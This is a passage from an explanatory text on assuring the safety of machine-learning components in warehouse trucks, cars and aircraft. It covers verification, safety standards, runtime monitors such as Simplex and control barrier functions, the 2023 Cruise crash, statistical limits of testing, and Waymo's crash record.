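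The method needs a lot of data. If the team spread its 1,600 approaches evenly over the 54 combinations, each would get about 30. Even with no misses among those 30, the estimated miss rate would be 3.1 per cent, three times the limit. Leaving out a condition such as posture would make the numbers look better, but it would bring back the problem of averages. *CUBICS* also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one right in front of the car.

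### Proving properties of a network

Testing an image classifier checks only the pictures in the test set, while formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs, though usually only those very close to known ones. Engineers most often verify *local robustness*, which means proving that no change below a given size to a correctly classified picture would alter the network's answer.

A tool can do this by calculating how far each number in the network could move. Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. Their values are 0.5 and 0.2, and each may change by up to 0.1. One neuron multiplies them by its weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero:

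*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.2)

The sum is smallest when *x*₁ is 0.4 and *x*₂ is 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.1. It is largest when *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.1, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. The neuron's output therefore always lies between 0.1 and 1.1.

A second neuron calculates *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network reports a person if *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.1 is positive. Because the tool uses only the two ranges, it has to allow for the lowest *h*₁ together with the highest *h*₂, which gives 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.3. The proof fails, even though this combination would require *x*₁ to be 0.4 and 0.6 at the same time, which is impossible.

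A better tool keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. Neither sum ever becomes negative, so the score simplifies to *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.3. Its lowest value is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so the tool has proved that the network reports a person for every permitted change.

The difficulty comes from neurons whose sums could be positive or negative. The tool has to consider both cases or use an approximation, which may be too loose for the proof to succeed. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million combinations, and a practical detector has far more than 20. Its input is also much larger, since one high-definition frame contains over 6 million values. These methods continue to improve, but Paterson and colleagues judged in 2025 that they did not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

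The truck's designers cannot prove that the detector reports a person whenever one is present, because they cannot write that property down mathematically. To do so, they would have to describe every picture of a person, and if they could do that, they would not need the network. This semantic gap would remain even with a faster tool.

Local robustness is a poor substitute because a proof of it covers only tiny changes to each pixel, and those are not the changes that matter. If a worker takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change a great deal, but the picture still shows the same worker. The proof does not cover that step, a different worker, or a worker the network missed to begin with.

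Engineers can make the property more meaningful by describing a physical change. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert, which models fog as a single quantity that affects the whole picture. For each picture in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that the detector's answer stays the same up to a certain density of fog. In their illustration, the detector's overall score falls below 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5. If the operational design domain excludes fog that thick, the result supports the robustness requirement. The result still depends on how closely the fog model resembles real fog, and it applies only to the pictures in the set.

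Proof is more useful when a network's inputs are physical quantities. For example, a small network that received the truck's speed and its distance from an obstacle could be required to "brake whenever the distance is below 3.02 m". Engineers can define every term in that requirement, but they would still depend on something else to measure the distance correctly.

### What the standards accept

Some safety standards forbid AI, and mature ones generally do not cover it, according to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I using existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

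One product can contain several classes. The truck's software might be sorted like this:

| Part | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The code library that does the network's arithmetic | I | Engineers can review it like any other program |
| A straight-line formula that predicts brake wear | I | Engineers can understand and check its two numbers |
| The detector, when it may miss one person in 100 | II | Data requirements and separate tests for each situation can supply the missing evidence |
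| The same detector, when it may miss one in 2.5 million | III | No known method can show this |

The last two rows contain the same network in two different jobs. Its class changes because the definition of class II refers to the necessary risk reduction, which is much greater for the second job.

The report also grades how a product uses AI. The truck's detector is at level A1, the most critical, because it makes decisions within a safety-related system. At the lowest level, D, the AI is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function. The AI may keep learning while in use only at level D.

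TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. A companion, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. The third part contains examples, and a committee vote on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

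The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this companion. In the draft scope that BSI circulated, the standard applies on its own to class I and together with TS 22440 to class II. It does not cover class III, although manufacturers may still use safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs class III software. The edition was still in development when the final vote closed on 13 November 2026. The final draft lists its treatment of AI as a clarification of scope and mostly refers readers to outside guidance. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the wording on the classes could still differ from the earlier draft.

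Car makers have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI that accompanies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its scope includes the verification and validation of learned components. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS contributed to the specification.

Aviation authorities are moving more gradually. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but not yet systems that act with little or no human intervention, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Applicants would have to show how they selected and labelled their data and that the system works within its declared domain, much as in AMLAS. In its account for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) adds that placing a human "in the loop" is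 not enough by itself.

Industry is writing a more technical document, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers only networks that learn from labelled data before release and do not change afterwards. The draft also excludes uses above development assurance level C, the level for functions whose failure would be "major". The committee chose this limit because the technology is new and it wanted to keep the risk to the aircraft low. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The planned publication date was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

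IEC 61508 bases its limit on whether engineers have good enough methods for the component, while the aviation draft bases its limit on how bad a failure would be. Severity is easier to judge consistently, but a limit based on it can exclude a component with unusually strong evidence. Researchers are already studying learned systems above level C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) deals with one at level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

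A limit based on severity also depends on the manufacturer rating the failure correctly. Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, which corresponds to level C.

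## Runtime monitors and safety filters

When engineers cannot verify a learned component well enough for its job, they can add a simpler mechanism that overrides it. This *runtime monitor* checks the machine as it runs and intervenes before the machine crosses a limit. Suppose the truck's maker wants a learned driving program that steers around pallets and sets its own speed. Nobody can prove that this program will never drive at a person, but it may be enough to prove that a monitor will stop the truck if it does.

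### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design, Simplex, combines a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller that can bring it to safety, and a switch that selects between them.

The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The three parts need very different proofs:

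| Part | On the truck | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller | The learned driving program | Nothing |
| Backup controller | Full braking | Starting from any recoverable state, the truck stays in recoverable states |
| Switch | A comparison of the clear distance with the stopping distance | The backup takes over before the truck can leave the recoverable states |

The main advantage of a runtime monitor is that the maker can retrain the driving program without repeating the safety proofs. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller, which here is the driving program. If it often drove at people, their safety would repeatedly depend on the brakes.

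The guarantee also depends on the computer that runs the backup and the switch. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), both must run in every control cycle, and a fault in the operating system can stop them. The truck could have a separate circuit that applies the brakes whenever the computer's regular signal does not arrive.

### The truck's stopping distance

Suppose the maker has also fitted faster electronics and stronger brakes. The delay falls from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, and the deceleration rises from 1 to 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, the truck now needs

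2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.6 m

to stop, instead of 3 m. With the same 2 cm allowance as before for travel between checks, the switch has to act at 1.62 m.

The same formula gives the highest safe speed for any clear distance. With 1.0 m clear, the truck can move at up to about 1.49 m/s, because at that speed it travels 0.45 m before the brakes act and 0.55 m while braking.

These figures assume that the person stands still. The truck takes 1.3 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, so the distance needed rises to about 3.7 m. With only 1.0 m clear, the safe speed drops from 1.49 to 0.43 m/s.

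The truck's operational design domain covers people moving at up to 1.5 m/s. A switch set for that speed would act at 3.55 m, which is 13 cm too late for the person walking at 1.6 m/s.

For a truck in a straight aisle, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance. For more complicated machines, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check whether it would still end safely. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

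The designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets command back. If it regained command as soon as the truck had slowed a little, it would speed up again, the switch would brake again, and the truck would keep jerking towards the person. The backup should therefore keep command until the truck has stopped and the aisle is clear.

### Control barrier functions

A *safety filter* can correct a command instead of replacing it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a common mathematical basis for such filters. They consider machines whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, for every state *x*,

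sup [*L_f h*(*x*) + *L_g h*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state, which for the truck consists of the clear distance *d* and the speed *v*.
- *u* is the command, here an acceleration, with negative values for braking.
- *f* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g* describes the effect of the command.
- *h*(*x*) is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
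- *L_f h*(*x*) is the rate at which *h* changes without a command, and *L_g h*(*x*)*u* is the change that the command adds.
- *α* is a function that always increases and is zero at zero.
- "sup" means the highest value that any available command can achieve.

In words, there must always be a command that keeps *h* from falling faster than *α* allows. The closer the machine is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly *h* may fall, and at the edge *h* must not fall at all.

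For the truck, *h* can be the clear distance minus the stopping distance, or *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/4, for a person who stands still. If *α*(*h*) is simply *h*, the acceleration may be at most (*h* − *v*)/(0.3 + *v*/2). At 2 m/s, this gives:

| Clear distance | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 2.4 | 0.31 m/s² |
| 3.6 m | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3.0 m | 1.4 | −0.46 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.4 | −1.23 m/s² |
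| 1.6 m | 0 | −1.54 m/s² |

The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the original one. If the driving program commands the truck to hold 2 m/s with 3 m clear, the truck instead brakes gently at 0.46 m/s². The hardest braking in the table is 1.54 m/s², and the brakes can deliver 2 m/s², so a permitted command always exists. This calculation treats the delay as a fixed margin, but a full proof would have to model the delay.

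The Simplex switch would not intervene until 1.62 m, and would then brake the truck as hard as possible. The filter starts to slow the truck at 3.6 m, which is gentler on the load but takes longer. With *α*(*h*) = 5*h*, the filter would start at 2.0 m.

Researchers disagree about which design is smoother in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say filters of this kind avoid the rapid switching, or chatter, that Simplex can cause. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a drawback of safety filters and recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power.

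### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars need a rule for keeping their distance from traffic that is itself moving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed one in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car following another in the same lane must keep a distance of at least

*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its reaction time *ρ*. The rear car then brakes at no less than *b*.

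Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car must then stay about 40 m behind. If its maker assumes braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls to 22 m. A cautious value of *b* leaves a gap that other drivers will fill, while an optimistic one makes the distance too short on a wet road. If the obstacle ahead is stationary and the rear vehicle does not accelerate, the formula is the same as the truck's.

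### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

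In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted three times over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the system was required first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for instance, or when its navigation has failed, because it might then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

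To decide how late the system should act, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, because an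 unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. Confirming the 98 per cent figure would also require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

The system's sensing problem is unusually easy because terrain doesn't move, so it can rely on GPS and a digital terrain database. The truck's monitor has a harder problem because it has to detect people, whose locations aren't on any map.

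### When the monitor needs learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish a monitor's rules from its picture of the surroundings. Engineers can verify the rules with conventional methods. But if a learned component supplies the picture and leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor will allow a path through that person. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and similar systems when the monitor uses the same picture as the main system.

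Some monitors avoid the problem because their test is simple. For example, a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation to check its position. A car on a public road has no such simple test, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers, like those in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a carefully verified shutdown system acts if both fail.

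In a car, the middle layer could have its own learned perception that reports obstacles without identifying them. The last layer would be a simple emergency braking system with no learned components. Suppose the main system recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The middle layer would treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes before the last layer had to brake hard. Only the last layer has to be dependable enough for the safety claim, and the other two are there to keep its harsh interventions rare.

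Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency systems, each for a narrow set of conditions they call a *micro-ODD*. Radar and hard braking might suit dense traffic, while a camera with conventional software could look further ahead on a motorway and slow the vehicle earlier. A detector would choose the right system for the conditions.

They raise serious objections to their own proposal:

- Emergency braking helps only with some accidents. One American classification of crashes has 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found existing systems no help at all in side-on collisions at junctions.
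- A monitor with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but engineers cannot verify it.
- Nobody can show that two learned perception systems fail independently.

One possible answer to the first objection is that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, when the only choices are to brake or swerve. But the monitor must still choose correctly between them. The detector for micro-ODDs is another weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without machine learning, but they do not demonstrate this.

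The layers suit the warehouse better than the road. The truck already has two: the person detector is the middle layer and the full-height scanner is the last. The scanner can be crude because nobody drives close behind the truck.

### False alarms and leaving the domain

A monitor makes so many checks that even a tiny error rate causes false alarms. At ten checks a second, the truck's monitor makes 144 million in a year of 4,000 operating hours. If one in a million is a false alarm, the truck stops unnecessarily 144 times a year, or about once every 28 operating hours.

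The designers could require two readings in a row before the truck brakes. This would remove almost all false alarms caused by random noise, but none caused by a sheet of plastic wrapping. It would also add 0.1 seconds to the delay, which would lengthen the stopping distance from 1.6 to 1.8 m.

The right balance between unnecessary and missed interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which must almost never interrupt a pilot without cause, with lift doors, which must almost never close on a person but can reopen for no reason because people can put up with that.

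A monitor also has to detect when the machine is leaving its operational design domain, because the monitor's calculations may not hold outside it. If a wet floor halves the truck's braking to 1 m/s², the truck needs 2.6 m to stop, and a switch set for 1.6 m acts a metre too late. The truck can test its brakes at the entrance to each aisle, but the test will not detect a puddle halfway along. A magnetic strip in the floor is a more dependable way to mark the edge of the loading dock than relying on a camera, because the truck does not have to interpret images. Novelty detectors can catch some conditions that nobody listed, but they miss dangerous scenes that look familiar.

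Once a machine has detected a problem, it needs a fallback manoeuvre. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, chose the manoeuvre according to how much of the driving system still worked. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. The industry calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) objects that this term makes the result sound safer than it is, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

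### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car in the next lane, which had no one on board. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report that it had commissioned, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the car could have avoided the woman only if it had begun to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it began 0.25 seconds before. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit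 her, their predicted paths already pointed to a collision, but the software checked only for collisions with the Cruise car itself.

The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to defend. Its collision detector had an inaccurate position for the woman, so it registered a side impact. After a side impact, the software was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not accept the position. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

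The car dragged the woman about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which a monitor treated as a fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so this was another functional insufficiency. In Simplex terms, the backup manoeuvre was not safe from every state in which the software could select it. The software also relied on the same perception that had lost track of the woman to select the manoeuvre. The wheel-speed monitor did not need that perception, and it ended the dragging even though it could not identify the cause.

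Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from the university's Center for Internet and Society, describes Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted and the company as known for working with defendants. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check exactly how the collision detector reached its result. But Exponent's conclusion about the pull-over is unfavourable to its client. Exponent found that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

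Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote operator before it moved again. Operators connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. A car that waits for permission can block traffic, and San Francisco had reported dozens of cases in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services. After a collision with a person, though, a few minutes of blocked traffic matter less than the risk of injuring that person further. Cruise updated the software and recalled its cars that November.

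The truck's designers face a similar conflict. Under a rule from their hazard analysis, a truck in a fire exit must drive clear when the alarm sounds, unless a person is in the way. But a truck that has just knocked someone over may not detect the person under its chassis. A pressure switch in the bumper can detect the contact without learned perception. The truck should then stay still, even during a fire alarm, until someone has looked underneath.

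## What testing and service records can show

The bumper switch, the scanner and the person detector each need their own evidence, but a buyer also wants to know how often the complete truck fails to stop. Engineers can measure this by running trucks and counting failed stops when failures are common. However, the truck's target is one failed stop in 4 million operating hours, and at that rate most tests will record no failures. Engineers therefore need to know what they can conclude from a test without failures.

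### The zero-failure rule

Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a truck exactly at the permitted rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without a failure:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

The test therefore has to last about three times the permitted average interval between failures. For the truck, that is 12 million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks runs 400,000 hours a year, so the test would take 30 years, or three times a truck's working life.

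The rule also works with distance. To support a claim of at most one collision per 3.85 million km, a car maker needs about 11.6 million km without a collision.

A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the test would take 19 million hours, or 47 years with 100 trucks. Even a truck with a tenth of the target failure rate has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 12 million hours, and so of failing the original test.

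Short records support only weak claims. The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident there. By the zero-failure rule, that record shows only that the machine harms fewer than about one patient in 170.

The rule holds only if the test resembles real use, somebody notices every failure, and neither the machine nor its surroundings change.

### Where testing runs out

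Two papers from 1993 explained why testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Demonstrating the strictest target would require 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take 1,000 computers about 340 years.

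Butler and Finelli also rejected two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict how reliable a program will become from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix bugs, but they still require far too much testing. The other shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli found no justification for that assumption, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted it.

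In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a test should change an engineer's mind. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour had prompted the earlier paper.

How well a failure-free record predicts future reliability depends on what the engineer believed beforehand. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 10,000, and its chance of failing in the next hour is about 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times the aviation limit.

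An engineer who was already confident would remain so, but very little of that confidence would come from the test. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the other evidence, such as a careful development process, was too weak to support such an extreme claim.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how often the safety function acts. For one that acts often, SIL 4 requires at least 300 million failure-free hours. For an emergency shutdown that is rarely needed, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would just be enough, and at one a minute they would take three weeks. The simulated emergencies would have to resemble real ones, though.

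*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) brought the same arithmetic to a wider audience by calculating how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A post in the discussion *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* quotes the accompanying RAND report's result that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

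Demonstrating a modest improvement takes even longer. RAND estimated that showing a 20 per cent lower death rate would take 5 billion miles, which the same fleet would need more than 200 years to drive. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters for a fleet with fewer than about ten fatal crashes, but it hardly changes the 5-billion-mile estimate, because even the improved cars would have more than 40 deaths over that distance.

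In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) noted that Kalra and Paddock reached the same conclusion as the two papers from 1993 without mentioning either. Another participant suspected that Kalra and Paddock had chosen their numbers to fit a conclusion. Strigini (2025) replied that the conclusion is right, and that the calculation is useful because it makes generous assumptions, such as that nothing ever changes. If a company has too little evidence even under that assumption, its claim is certainly too optimistic.

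### Starting from what engineers already know

Most manufacturers know something about a machine before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation lets them count that knowledge. Suppose analysis and component tests have left the truck's designers 90 per cent sure that it meets its target. They think that if it does not, it fails ten times as often as permitted. After 332,000 failure-free hours, they can be 95 per cent sure that it meets the target. A fleet of 100 trucks would reach that confidence in ten months instead of 30 years.

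The time saved comes from the designers' opinions. If they had been only 50 per cent sure at the start, they would have needed more than three years. If they had thought that a bad truck would fail only 1.5 times as often as permitted, they would have needed 15 years, because such a truck is hard to tell from a good one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares this kind of reasoning with RAND's. Strigini, whose group did the work, considers it more realistic because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence. But he also stresses that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand, so a regulator who doubts the designers' figure of 90 per cent has no reason to accept their figure of ten months.

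### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so engineers can try to extrapolate from them. Suppose 100 trucks stop for people 250,000 times a year and record how much space is left each time:

| Space left | Stops a year |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | 2,500 |
| Less than 0.75 m | 250 |
| Less than 0.5 m | 25 |

The number of stops that leave less than a given distance falls by a factor of ten for each quarter of a metre that the distance shrinks. If the pattern continues, 2.5 stops a year will leave less than 0.25 m, and the trucks will hit someone once every four years. That is one encounter in a million, two and a half times the permitted rate. The designers have learned this after one year, possibly before anyone was hurt.

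The extrapolation assumes that collisions are the most extreme near misses. This is reasonable for worn brakes, which gradually reduce the space left, but wrong for a controller whose output sticks at "drive", because the truck may have left plenty of space at every stop before the controller failed and it did not brake.

### Simulating rare situations more often

A simulator can run day and night without endangering anyone. By 2020, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation and just over 20 million on roads. But a simulator that reproduces ordinary driving spends nearly all its time on uneventful trips.

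*Importance sampling* simulates rare situations more often than they occur, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. People crouch behind a pallet in one of every 10,000 of the truck's encounters. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters and put a crouching person in half of them. Crouching is then 5,000 times as common as in the warehouse, so each failure in that half counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. If the simulated truck fails to stop for 50 of these people, the estimated rate of such failures is 50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000, or one per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million encounters to produce 50 such failures.

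The other half of the runs provides much weaker evidence. Each failure in that half counts about twice, which is 10,000 times as much as a failure with a crouching person. Even if those 5,000 runs contain no failures, the truck could still fail in one of every 1,700 ordinary encounters. The method is efficient only for dangers that the engineers have chosen to make more common in the runs.

The estimate also assumes that the engineers know how often people crouch, and that the simulated camera misses the same people as the real one. If people crouch three times as often as the engineers think, the estimate will be a third of the true figure, however many encounters they simulate.

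### Testing redundant parts separately

A design with several channels can reduce the data needed even further. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the regulatory approval of a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling works for BMW, and his co-authors come from two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich.

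In their introductory example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, as *CUBICS* does, gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if any two sensors miss the same person. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is about

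(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who tested only the complete car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. More channels could reduce it further. This reduction is calculated from invented numbers, not measured in BMW's project.

The estimate also depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, for instance because the pedestrian is standing in thick spray. The car's real failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, yet 1,000 encounters have only a 10 per cent chance of including even one such case. Directly ruling out shared failures at a rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters, so the method would no longer save any testing.

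Werling and colleagues assume that failures are independent, but only for a first analysis. They note that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, and that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. They draw a network of such influences and estimate each link from its own data. Where they know of a shared cause, they can estimate failure rates separately with and without it. They concede that it is hard to measure how strongly failures depend on each other when failures are so rare.

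Planned experiments are recommended for finding the important influences. In one example, engineers study how a sensor's detection distance depends on four factors: the position and angle of a vehicle jutting into the lane, the car's own speed and the rain. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 test runs and shows no significant effect of the angle, because its two effects cancel out at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each takes only 96 runs and reveals the angle's effect.

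All these estimates then go into a simulation. In another example with invented numbers, 100,000 simulated encounters with a partly blocked lane give an estimate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries of at least medium severity per hour of driving, which is about ten times the car's entire allowance. The engineers also use the simulation to improve the design. They find that speed is the main cause and limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane.

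### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis now provide a service record large enough for some direct comparisons. Waymo publishes the largest one. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five urban areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

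| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less common, and those that injured cyclists were 86 per cent less common.

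The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for ordinary passenger vehicles on the same kinds of street, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also increases the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

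Waymo acknowledges that its record does not yet support a claim about deaths. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles RAND calculated were needed, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. RAND's rate also includes motorways, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

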